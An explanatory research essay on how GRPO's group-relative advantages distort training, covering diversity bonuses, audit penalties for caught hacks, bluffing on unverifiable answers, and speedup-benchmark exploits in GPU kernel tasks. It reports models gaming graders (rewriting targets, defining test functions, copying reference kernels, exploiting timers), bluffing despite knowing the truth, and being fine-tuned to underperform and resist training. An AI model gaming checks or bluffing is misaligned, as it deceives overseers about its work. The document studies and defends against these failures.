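*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives an example of how much this can reduce payoffs. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets 0. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 1 and the player who chose B gets 2. A pays more whatever the other player does, 4 rather than 2 against A and 1 rather than 0 against B. Yet only B is stable in Schaffer's sense, because a player who chooses B against A gives up 2 points but finishes 1 point ahead of the other player.

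GRPO with two samples would lead to the same choice. If a model could only answer A or B and earned these rewards, two identical answers would each get an advantage of zero, while in a mixed pair B would get +0.5 and A would get -0.5. Every nonzero update would therefore make B more likely, until the model earned 0 instead of 4. REINFORCE would train the model to choose A.

A less negative α does not always help a group. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) analyses games in which players put a positive, zero or negative weight on each other's payoffs. A higher weight never lowers the group's payoff at stable equilibria, but it can at unstable ones. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle for six rewards taken from recent methods, each with two, four and eight answers. In all 18 cases, GRPO did no better than REINFORCE, and REINFORCE did no better than α =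 +1. All three did equally well under one way of rewarding at least one correct answer. When only valid answers that appeared once in the group earned a reward, GRPO with two answers reached 3 percent of the result for α = +1. When the reward was for matching a target distribution, GRPO with two answers had a negative average reward, at -31 percent of the result for α = +1.

"Spite" here describes the arithmetic, not the model's aims. The model writes each answer without seeing the others or their scores, so an answer cannot be an attempt to beat them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* discusses models in which evolution selects spiteful preferences because other agents know about them and respond to the commitment they signal. The bias in GRPO arises without such a preference, because the training program computes it after the answers are complete.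 An agent that deliberately pursued its rank would be a separate problem, and changing the advantage formula might not remove that aim.

The failure also differs from ordinary reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up. In the game with A and B, training lowers the reward that the designer measures. Each update favours a lead over the rest of the group, and the leads within a group always add up to zero.

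### Crediting an answer for what it adds

A designer could try to fix the sign by giving every answer the group's total reward. But under GRPO all the rewards in a group would then be equal and all advantages zero. Gao and colleagues instead propose Team-GRPO, which asks how much the group would lose without the answer:

advantage = R(group) - (K/(K - 1)) × R(group without the answer)

R is the total reward of a set of answers, recalculated as if that set were the whole group. The factor K/(K - 1) adjusts for the missing member. The second term does not depend on the answer in question, so it is a proper baseline. The first term contains the answer's own reward and its effect on the others, each with a weight of +1.

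In an example with w = 2, three answers each have quality 0.8, two of them are copies of each other, and the average distance to the other two answers replaces the single distance. Each copy gets a reward of 1.6 and the different answer gets 2.4, for a total of 5.6. Without the different answer, the two copies get a total of 1.6, so the different answer's advantage is 5.6 - 1.5 × 1.6 = 3.2. Without one of the copies, the remaining two answers get a total of 4.8, so each copy's advantage is 5.6 - 1.5 × 4.8 = -1.6. GRPO gives the different answer an advantage of +0.53 and each copy -0.27. After allowing for GRPO's shorter step, these advantages are a quarter of the correct size, as the formula for the lost fraction predicts.

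With only two answers, removing one leaves a single answer, whose diversity is undefined. In that case, Team-GRPO gives each answer the pair's total minus an estimate of that total based on the other answer and the rest of the batch. If the estimate is 3.2 in the earlier example, the two different answers get +1.6 each and the two copies get -1.6 each.

Research on teams of learning agents has long used the same device, called difference rewards. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer consider many agents that should together maximise one overall score. If every agent receives the whole score, each has the right incentives but can hardly detect its own contribution. They compare this to stock options, which motivate employees better in a small company than in a large one. They therefore subtract from each agent's reward the score the group would have had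 if that agent had made some fixed move instead. The agent can't influence the subtracted part, so whatever raises its reward still raises the overall score, and much of the noise disappears. The fixed move can be doing nothing, which amounts to removing the agent, but a move close to its average usually works better.

Estimating what would have happened otherwise is often the hard part. A well-known method called COMA learns a function that predicts the value of the agents' joint actions. Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid learning this function by taking differences of the reward itself, and train a network to estimate the reward when its formula is unknown. The task is easier in Team-GRPO because the answers already exist and do not react to each other, so the training program can delete one and recompute the rewards exactly.

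For rewards built from pairwise distances, this takes only some extra arithmetic. If a judge has to assess the whole set at once, each group needs K more calls to the judge. The updates are also noisier. In an exact calculation for one diversity bonus, the variance after adjusting for step size was 5.3 times that of GRPO's leave-one-out version with three answers, 1.7 times with four and 2.1 times with eight. Sampling more prompts per update reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias, which was 39 to 86 percent of the true gradient in the same calculation.

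### Where a trained model comes to rest

The theory predicts the resting point of training, the probabilities at which the average update is zero. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to choose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer's reward was the quality of the chosen option plus w times the share of the other answers that differed from it. Training ran for 500 steps, and the researchers read the model's probabilities directly from its output layer.

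At a resting point, every option with nonzero probability has the same value of own(y) + α ext(y). For an option with probability p, that value is its quality plus w(1 + α)(1 - p), apart from a constant. With four answers and w = 1, GRPO's 1 + α is 2/3. The best option, with quality 1, and the second, with quality 0.5, then have equal values at probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, because 1 + (2/3) × 0.125 equals 0.5 + (2/3) × 0.875. The other two options have lower values, so their probabilities fall to zero.

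| Method, with w = 1 | Predicted probabilities (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0 | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0 |
| REINFORCE, K = 2 | 75.0, 25.0, 0, 0 | 75.8, 24.2, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 54.1, 28.5, 13.6, 3.8 |

In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the predicted and actual probabilities differed by a total of at most 0.018 across the four options. GRPO with two answers chose the best option every time, even when w was 5. Because little besides the training rule can affect the results in such a small task, it tests the mathematics well but is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

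GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries, is a more realistic test. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the country's distribution. Its reward was twice the share of people in that country who gave the same answer, minus the fraction of the group's other answers that were the same. On average, this reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the population's. With only two samples, however, both answers receive the same penalty if they match and no penalty if they differ. The penalty therefore never affects how the two compare, and when they differ, the more popular answer always scores higher.

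Gao and colleagues trained on 32,372 combinations of question and country, and tested on 510 new questions. They measured error as the sum of squared differences between the model's and the population's probabilities. The untrained model had an error of 0.20. GRPO with two samples raised it to 0.49, and on 97 percent of test items at least nine-tenths of the model's samples were identical. Since the average reward is a constant minus this error, two-sample GRPO left the model with a lower average reward than before training. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08 with the same number of samples, and REINFORCE to 0.13. With four or eight samples, GRPO's error was 0.18, slightly better than no training, while Team-GRPO's stayed near 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help.

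Open-ended prompts gave a similar result. For NoveltyBench, which scores ten answers to each prompt, the reward was quality × (1 + w × average distance), with w = 2. Utility in the table is the total quality of the new answers, with later ones given less weight.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
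| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The model trained with GRPO on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten samples when asked for a random prime number below 50. A user who wants one good answer may still prefer this model, because its first answers scored highest. Raising w from 0.25 to 2 made the answers more alike during GRPO training, as expected from the two-answer example.

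Team-GRPO mostly preserved the untrained model's variety, and its clearer gain was in quality. Because the reward model used in training and the benchmark's scorer came from the same developer, Gao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge answers to 100 prompts. It found 4.36 distinct answers for Team-GRPO on pairs, 2.27 for GRPO and 4.09 for the untrained model. The NoveltyBench averages cover three training runs per method, all with the same 9-billion-parameter model, so the effects may differ in size for other models. The identity is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on these measurements.

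### When a larger bonus is enough

A designer who knows that GRPO keeps only a fraction of the bonus could simply make the bonus larger. This works exactly if the bonus is symmetric, meaning that two answers receive the same amount for differing from each other. The designer must then multiply w by

2(K - 1) / (K - 2)

which is 3 for four answers and 7/3 for eight. In the four-option task, GRPO with four answers and w = 3 ended at 53.8, 28.6, 13.0 and 4.6 percent, almost the same as Team-GRPO with w = 1. With two answers the formula divides by zero, and no bonus is large enough.

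Multiplying quality by distance, as DARLING does, makes the bonus asymmetric, because the better answer in a pair gets a larger bonus for the same distance. Part of the bonus then acts as a transfer from the worse answer to the better one. The transfer cancels in the group's total, so it doesn't affect the true gradient, but it enters the GRPO gradient with a weight of K/(K - 1). Increasing w strengthens the transfer along with the useful part, so in general no value of w reproduces the true gradient.

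The remaining loss can still be small with larger groups. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, GRPO with the best weight w reached on average 11 percent of Team-GRPO's result with two answers, 89 percent with four and 96 percent with eight. Most of the published diversity methods that Gao and colleagues examined use between 8 and 64 answers per prompt, so a well-chosen w may recover most of what GRPO loses in them, although the designer has to choose it again whenever the group size changes.

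## Dividing rewards by the spread of the group

The calculations above left out the last step of GRPO in its original form, the division by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward - group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The spite described earlier comes from the subtraction and arises only when answers affect each other's rewards. The division causes problems even when answers don't affect each other's rewards, because it makes the advantage nonlinear in the reward.

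The sample standard deviation divides the sum of the squared deviations by K - 1 instead of K before taking the square root. If the program uses it, the squared advantages in a group add up to K - 1 (ignoring ε) unless all the rewards are equal. A group with rewards between 0.50 and 0.51 therefore gets advantages as large as a group with the same pattern of rewards between 0 and 100. The size of an update depends on both how good the model's answers are and how much they vary.

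Suppose seven of eight answers have a reward of 0 and one has a lower reward.

| Reward of the bad answer | Advantages without division (bad answer, each other) | Advantages with division (bad answer, each other) |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.875, +0.125 | -2.47, +0.35 |
| -10 | -8.75, +1.25 | -2.47, +0.35 |
| -1,000 | -875, +125 | -2.47, +0.35 |

The limit exists because deviations from a mean add up to zero. If one answer's reward is e below the mean, the deviations of the other K - 1 rewards add up to e. The spread is smallest when those K - 1 deviations are equal, and the standard deviation is then e√K/(K - 1). An advantage therefore cannot exceed (K - 1)/√K in either direction, which is 2.47 for eight answers and 3.75 for sixteen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They also prove that as one reward falls without limit while the rest stay within a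 fixed range, its advantage approaches -(K - 1)/√K and every other advantage approaches +1/√K.

An extreme reward also hides the differences between the other answers, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. Suppose that in a group of eight, four correct answers score 1, three wrong answers score 0, and the eighth answer scores -1,000. The advantages of a correct and a wrong answer then differ by only 0.003, compared with 1.87 if the eighth answer had scored 0, so training reinforces the three wrong answers almost as strongly as the four correct ones.

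### Penalties for hacks that an audit catches

The cap matters most when a designer relies on occasional heavy penalties. Li and colleagues study training with a weak check that is easy to run but that the model can game, and a stronger check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. In one of their tasks, Countdown-Code, the model writes an arithmetic expression that should reach a target number, along with a test for it. It can cheat by changing the target to whatever its expression equals. An answer that passes the weak check earns 1.2, a well-formed answer that fails it earns 0.2, and a malformed answer earns 0.

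Suppose the designer wants hacks to earn -0.8 on average but can audit only 28 percent of passing answers. Inverse-propensity weighting, a standard statistical method, compensates for the missed hacks by making the penalty for caught ones larger. If an uncaught hack earns 1.2, a caught hack must get -5.94, because 0.28 × (-5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 ≈ -0.8.

Now take a group with four hacks and four honest failures, and suppose the audit catches one hack.

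| | Caught hack | Each uncaught hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, with division | none | +0.94 | -0.94 |
| One caught, with division | -2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 |
| One caught, without division | -5.75 | +1.39 | +0.39 |

Training still reinforces the three uncaught hacks, and more strongly than the honest failures. Subtracting the mean does this on its own, since the division leaves the proportions within the group unchanged. The division does harm by changing how much one group counts relative to another. Without it, a group with a caught hack has much larger advantages than a group in which the audit missed everything, and the rare large penalties make up for the misses. The division makes both groups count equally, so the penalties no longer make up for the misses.

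Li and colleagues add up the hacks' advantages, divide by the size of the group, and average over the possible audit outcomes. The result is +0.016 for this group, so training slightly favours hacking. The result would be -0.468 with a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. As the audit rate approaches zero, the result approaches +0.468, however heavy the penalty. Foster and Young's unskilled fund managers had a similar incentive to gamble, because no manager could pay the fine in full.

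To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, for 40 steps, starting from a checkpoint at which a quarter of its answers were hacks. With inverse-propensity penalties and no division, hacks fell to 0.8 percent of answers in the last ten steps. With the division, they levelled off at 19 percent. The run with the division produced slightly more correct answers in those steps, 42.5 percent against 38.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but hacks also stayed below 1 percent in two further runs without the division.

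### Reversing the penalty instead of enlarging it

Li and colleagues propose a different correction. If a is the reward for passing and b the reward for an ordinary failure, a caught hack gets 2b - a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In Countdown-Code, this reward is -0.8. If the auditor checks every passing answer in the group of four hacks and four failures, each hack's advantage changes from +0.94 to -0.94. Giving caught hacks only the failure reward b would make all eight rewards equal, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

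The auditor should also check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, because catching a hack there undoes a much stronger push toward hacking. A hack that is the only pass among eight answers has an advantage of 2.47, but if seven of the eight pass by hacking, each has an advantage of only 0.35.

In Countdown-Code, this method cut hacking to 0.08 percent in the last ten steps. Auditing random groups, with the same penalty and the same share of passing answers, left hacking at 50 percent in the one run that tested this. The researchers repeated the comparison three times on LeetCode programming problems, where a model can cheat by defining the test function that the grader then runs. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. Auditing random groups left it at 36 to 52 percent, compared with 53 percent without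 audits, and required almost twice as many audits.

The LeetCode runs also show that the size of a penalty can matter little once rewards are divided by the group's spread. A penalty of -0.25 suppressed hacking as well as the usual -2.5 did, though in only one run. When the audit budget fell to a tenth of the passing answers, hacking persisted at 40 and 45 percent in two runs. Raising the penalty to -11.5 held hacking near 2 percent for a while, but it climbed to 10 percent by the end of training and to 45 percent soon after training resumed. Extreme penalties can still help in some groups, because a caught hack also shrinks the positive advantages of uncaught hacks in the same group. In two other runs with a penalty of -11.5 and a larger audit budget, auditing single answers left 32 to 39 percentage points less hacking than auditing random whole groups.

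Another solution is to enlarge the correction after the division instead of before it, which gives the same average update as a full audit. This also reduced hacking in Countdown-Code, but the trained models scored 8 to 11.5 points lower on new problems than models trained with the method based on the groups with the fewest passes. Running a full audit worked about as well as that method, so the lower scores came from the noise of the enlarged corrections. All these results come from short training runs on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assume that the strong check is reliable. If it has blind spots, a model could still learn to exploit them.

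### When the hack is the only success

The limit on how strongly a response can be penalized is also the limit on how strongly it can be reinforced, and a hack can reach that limit. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program, and an incorrect one scored 0. In early experiments, smaller models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often copied the reference program or wrapped it in other code instead of writing a kernel.

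A copy of the original kernel is correct and runs about as fast, so it would score about 1.3. If the other fifteen kernels in a group of sixteen fail, the copy gets the maximum advantage of 3.75. If eight kernels score 1.3 and the other eight fail, each successful kernel gets only 0.97. Without the division, the two advantages would be 1.22 and 0.65, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of a lone success. It also gives a lone success 3.75 whatever its score, so a very slow copy gets the same advantage as an excellent kernel.

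Baronio and colleagues suggest that hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and that the normalisation therefore reinforced them disproportionately. They did not test this by training without the division, but switched to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that could write correct kernels often enough to compete with the hacks. This model left the hard operations to the existing library and rewrote only the simple ones, so they gave a score of 0 to any answer that used the library's functions.

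On hard prompts, often only one answer in a group is correct, so dividing by the group's spread changes how much a model learns from prompts of different difficulty. The total advantage of the correct answers in a group of eight measures the size of this change.

| Correct answers out of eight | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.74 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.47 |

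Dividing by the spread raises the push from a group with one correct answer from 44 percent to 66 percent of the push from a balanced group. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore gain weight, although balanced ones still count most. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), by Bereket and Leskovec, Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias related to question difficulty, and they removed the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The extra weight is useful when the rare rewarded answer is a correct proof, but it reinforces a rare hack just as strongly.

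Another distortion on easy and hard prompts occurs even without the division. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, since the others produce no update. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 57 percent of its groups of eight are mixed, and the average success rate in those groups is 17.6 percent. The baseline in mixed groups is therefore too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this error.

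The consequences seem smaller than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is correct on average over all groups, including the uniform ones. They also stress that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In this example, the average advantage of a correct answer is 0.79 instead of 0.9, but nearly all of that shortfall comes from the harmless factor (K - 1)/K described earlier, which is 7/8 for every prompt here.

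### Groups with identical rewards

When all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, with or without the division. This happens in fewer than 1 percent of groups when the model's success rate is 50 percent, but in 66 percent of groups when the success rate is 5 percent and in 92 percent of groups when it is 99 percent.

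Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two models only on maths problems that each had solved in all eight of its attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score over eight tests from 28.2 to 28.9 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the one with 4 billion. The most effective remedy had the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight, which raised the scores to 31.5 and 41.2.

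Making the advantages nonzero was not enough. In one variant, the researchers added imaginary rewards of zero when computing the mean and standard deviation, so that all eight correct answers had positive advantages. This helped the smaller model somewhat, but with two added zeros the larger one ended at 32.9, below its score before training. Unlike the wrong solutions, the zeros gave the model nothing to avoid and only strengthened what it already did.

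When every answer to a prompt fails, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) samples more answers, for example 20 with more random word choices, and trains only on the correct ones. Its 7-billion-parameter model for images and text averaged 55.1 percent on four tests, compared with 54.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. Extra sampling cannot help if a model never succeeds, even if it is capable of the task. In April 2026, researchers reported that models fine-tuned to underperform can resist training.

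### Small differences and overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the group's spread turns even a slight difference in one reward into an almost full-strength training signal. Suppose a reward model, a program trained to judge quality, scores seven images at 0.80 and one at 0.81, but its scores are accurate only to within 0.02. The eighth image gets an advantage of about +2.47, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0, although its lead may be noise. Pref-GRPO uses win rates to avoid this amplification.

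Bereket and Leskovec concluded that dividing by the spread made their forecasting models overconfident. They trained language models to predict the probability of events with two possible outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what actually happened, so honest forecasts score best on average. Models trained with GRPO, which divides by the spread, became highly overconfident. Models trained on the same reward with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as predicted. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others but does not divide by the spread.

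For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.95.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.95 over 0.8 in log score | +0.17 | -1.39 | -0.14 |
| Advantage of 0.95 with division | +0.71 | -0.71 | +0.42 |

The bolder forecast usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, so the log score favours the honest forecast on average. With two answers in a group, dividing by the spread makes the small wins and large losses equal in size, so only the frequency of winning matters, and the bolder forecast wins 80 percent of the time. The same happens with any pair of forecasts for this event, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. Contestants in a winner-take-all forecasting tournament also have a reason to exaggerate, but that organiser chose to reward rank,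 whereas this designer chose a scoring rule that rewards honesty and the division turned it into a rank signal for every pair of answers. In larger groups, some differences in margin remain, but the division still shrinks the rare large losses the most.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

Safe and risky answers also compete when a grader can confirm only one of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ask a model whether a Python function is correct. If the model calls it buggy and gives an input that makes it fail, a test can confirm the bug, and the model earns r. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" earns b without a check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only with probability p, the chance that the model finds a working counterexample.

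If the training program only subtracts the group's mean from each reward, it favours the honest attempt, on average, in groups that contain both kinds of answer when pr is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions with small models, using logic puzzles, code, and school maths in which "I don't know" was the safe answer. They measured honesty as the share of relevant items on which the model gave the honest answer, and counted a run as a collapse if it ended with honesty at 20 percent or less. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

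When pr/b was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. In one logic condition with p = 0.77, all four runs at pr/b = 0.95 became less honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honesty. Their success rate had risen to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. As a control, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward as at the start but no reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below this threshold of 1, all the control runs collapsed. Of the runs with a real check, five stayed honest, two were undecided and two collapsed.

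Training on correct functions makes the answer "correct" more likely for buggy functions too, so runs slightly above the threshold often became less honest before they improved. When the reward for finding bugs was too high, models called fewer of the correct functions correct. At pr/b = 3, that share fell from 80 to 45 percent for one code model and from 74 to 52 percent for another after 100 steps.

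In one of the logic conditions, the collapsed models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally, although their answers no longer reflected the difference. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, correctly ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, 92 to 99 percent of the time. This supports calling the behavior a "bluff", since the models still had the information they needed to answer honestly.

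None of these runs divided by the standard deviation, but doing so would move the threshold. In a group with one bluff and one honest attempt, where r is greater than b, the honest attempt gets +0.71 if it succeeds and -0.71 if it fails, however far apart the two rewards are. It therefore has the better average whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.77, dividing lowers the threshold from r = 1.3b to r = b. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would also fall to r = b for their groups of eight.

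Dividing by the spread can also make it impossible to favour honest answers by raising their reward. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, tripling the reward for honest answers favours them without the division, because 0.4 × 3 is above 1. With the division, no reward would be large enough in a group of two, because the honest attempt scores lower than the other more often than it scores higher.

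### Keeping or dropping the division

Dividing by the spread is useful in practice because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. A designer can train on tasks scored from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 without giving the second kind a hundred times the influence. Yang and colleagues, who criticise group-relative advantages, say the division mainly stabilises the size of updates. The cap can also protect training from a faulty grader. If the grader gives one answer a score of -1,000, undivided advantages could ruin the whole update.

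Dividing by the spread also does relatively little damage when an answer either passes or fails a reliable check. Correct answers always have positive advantages and wrong ones negative advantages, so the division changes only the weight of each prompt. The case for dropping the division is much stronger when the size of a reward carries information, as it does in a log score, an enlarged audit penalty or the reward for an honest answer.

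One direct comparison favours dropping the division by the group's spread. Li and colleagues compared three pairs of Countdown-Code runs, with audits of the groups with the fewest passes. Late in training, the share of correct answers was 4 to 11 points higher without the division. The models also wrote 18 to 30 percent more text. On new problems, the gain was only about 2 points in the two runs they tested. In one of those runs, almost a fifth of the answers gave no usable result, nearly all because they reached the length limit.

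Li, Tian and colleagues keep a form of the division but first compress each reward's distance from a robust estimate of the centre, so that an outlier no longer hides the differences between the other answers. This suits rewards with occasional scoring errors, but it also caps heavy penalties that the designer intended. Dividing every reward by a constant fixed before training preserves those penalties, because the advantage stays linear in the reward. However, the designer has to choose a constant for each task and loses the protection against scoring errors.

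## Changing the benchmark instead of the performance

An agent can also leave its own results alone and make the benchmark worse. Language models that learn to speed up code have an opportunity to do this, because designers usually reward them with a ratio:

speedup = reference time / own time

If the agent's program and the reference program both take 10 milliseconds, the speedup is 1. An agent that cuts its time to 5 milliseconds scores 2, and so does one that leaves its time at 10 and slows the reference to 20. Slowing the reference by any factor raises the score as much as speeding up the agent's program by that factor. But if no correct program can finish in less than 4 milliseconds, speeding up a correct program cannot raise the score above 2.5, while nothing limits how slow the reference can become. Scoring the difference in times would not help, because slowing the reference from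 10 to 20 milliseconds gains 10 milliseconds, twice as much as halving the agent's time.

### Timing a kernel

Most of the evidence concerns kernels, the graphics-chip programs that Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin to write. KernelBench, a widely used test, has 250 tasks, each with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Software called a harness runs the reference and the new kernel on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree closely, and times both programs.

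In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with GRPO on this speedup. The same kernel can take different times on the same chip, so they ran the reference and the kernel in pairs, in random order, for 30 minutes per kernel. Whatever slows the chip during a pair of runs affects both times and partly cancels out, which is the same reason Holmström gave for comparing workers. However, running the two programs side by side may let the kernel's code interfere with the reference.

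Early in the project, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8 percent) exploited a fault in the timing. The harness timed only one queue of work on the chip, and these programs put work in other queues. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the calculations were no faster. After Li and colleagues corrected the timing and added other checks, the trained model reached a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Even with correct timing, a mean of ratios depends heavily on a few tasks. The best kernel was 120 times as fast as its reference, and it alone contributes 0.48 to the mean of 3.12.

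### What the hacks act on

| What the hack changes | General method | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's measured time | Give the reference extra work, or make it run under slower settings | No upper limit |
| The agent's own measured time | Do work that the timer misses, reuse stored results, postpone the calculation, or shrink the task | No upper limit |
| The comparison itself | Call the reference's own operations and present them as a new kernel | About 1 |

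Attacks on the reference seem to be the rarest. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a program made the reference do useless calculations before each timed run, for a reported 93,862-fold speedup. The agent responsible was told to hack the test and could read the grading code. Agents that could read the code found this method twice, while agents that couldn't read it never found the method in 49 attempts on the same task. The case shows that the method works, but not that an agent in ordinary training would find it.

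Hacks that reduce the agent's own measured time are better documented. Besides the timing fault, Li and colleagues found programs that reduced the size of the task and programs that stored results for reuse. Users of the test also noticed programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the harness checked the answer, after the clock had stopped. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that returned stored outputs, which produced reported speedups above 1,000 times on a task where the researchers' final kernel reached 93 times.

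A very large speedup does not prove hacking, though. Another of Luo and colleagues' kernels, produced under rules against stored results, reached 1,101 times the speed of its reference. The task was to select the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. For shorter lists, the kernel returned everything, while the reference still calculated every score. Much of the speedup came from this wasted work in the reference. The same kernel was only about 21 times as fast as the equivalent in FlashInfer, a library of optimised kernels. The kernel that was 93 times as fast as PyTorch was about twice as fast as FlashInfer's. Researchers can therefore raise a reported speedup by choosing a weak reference, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

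Hacks of the comparison resemble closet indexing, since the agent delivers the benchmark's result and presents it as its own work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels and lists six kinds of hack, all of this type. Some programs called the reference's operation directly, sometimes with an added kernel that only copied the result or added zeros to it. Others contained a real kernel but ignored its output, placed it in a branch that never ran, or never called it.

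These hacks can pay even though they produce no speedup. Tehrani and colleagues gave an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one

σ(speedup - 0.8)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and PyTorch's compiler supplies the reference time. Before training, GPT-5's correct kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 0.73, so they were typically slower than the reference. At that speed, an honest kernel earns 0.48. A disguised copy as fast as the reference would earn 0.55, and would be less likely to contain a mistake and earn 0. The formula does reduce the reward for extreme hacks. A speedup of 2 earns 0.77, while one of 93,862 earns practically 1, so the hack is worth only about 30 percent more than the honest kernel.

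### Keeping the reference out of reach

The simplest protection is to stop the agent from editing anything except its own kernel, as Luo and colleagues did. But a running kernel can still affect the reference, for example by changing settings that the two programs share. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore restore the required settings before timing the reference. They also reject code that alters the reference or the timer. Finally, they keep the reference's output in memory until they have checked the kernel's, so that the kernel cannot reuse that memory and return the reference's output as its own.

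Copies of the reference require a different check. Tehrani and colleagues traced which code each program could reach and gave a reward of 0 if that code included no custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the program never calls, but not one that copies the reference's result, so they had GPT-5 check the remaining programs for known and unknown hacks. Li and colleagues similarly used a model to examine sudden jumps in reward alongside the three most similar past hacks. They also capped standardised rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which limits how strongly training can reinforce any single program, whether or not it is a hack.

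Zhong and colleagues automated the search for such defences. One language model tries to hack the harness, another patches it, and the patch is kept only if an honest solution still passes. After running this process on KernelBench for a day, they tested the patched harness on one task. The success rate fell from 62 percent to zero for 133 attacks based on published hacks, and from 76 percent to zero for 49 attacks devised by a stronger model.

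The result is less reassuring than it sounds because an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. A program that doubled the reference's time would have counted as a failed attack. The hardened harness also rejected every honest kernel at first, because the reference solution used to check the patches never loaded a custom kernel in the standard way. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, the harness accepted 98 percent of one model's honest attempts and still blocked the attacks. One of the relaxed defences ran each trial in a separate process, so the final results do not show how much that separation helps.

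### Scoring against a hardware limit

A more thorough remedy is to compare the kernel with something that no program can slow down. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a test of 235 kernel tasks from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate the shortest time in which a chip could do the work. A chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes to and from memory, so the limit is

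limit = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes / bytes per second)

Suppose a task must perform 50,000 operations and move 1,000 bytes, on a chip that can perform 1,000 operations and move 10 bytes per nanosecond. The operations take 50 nanoseconds and the transfers take 100, so the task needs at least 100 nanoseconds.

Ranking kernels by their distance to the hardware limit instead of their speedup over PyTorch changes the order considerably. Across all the tasks, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

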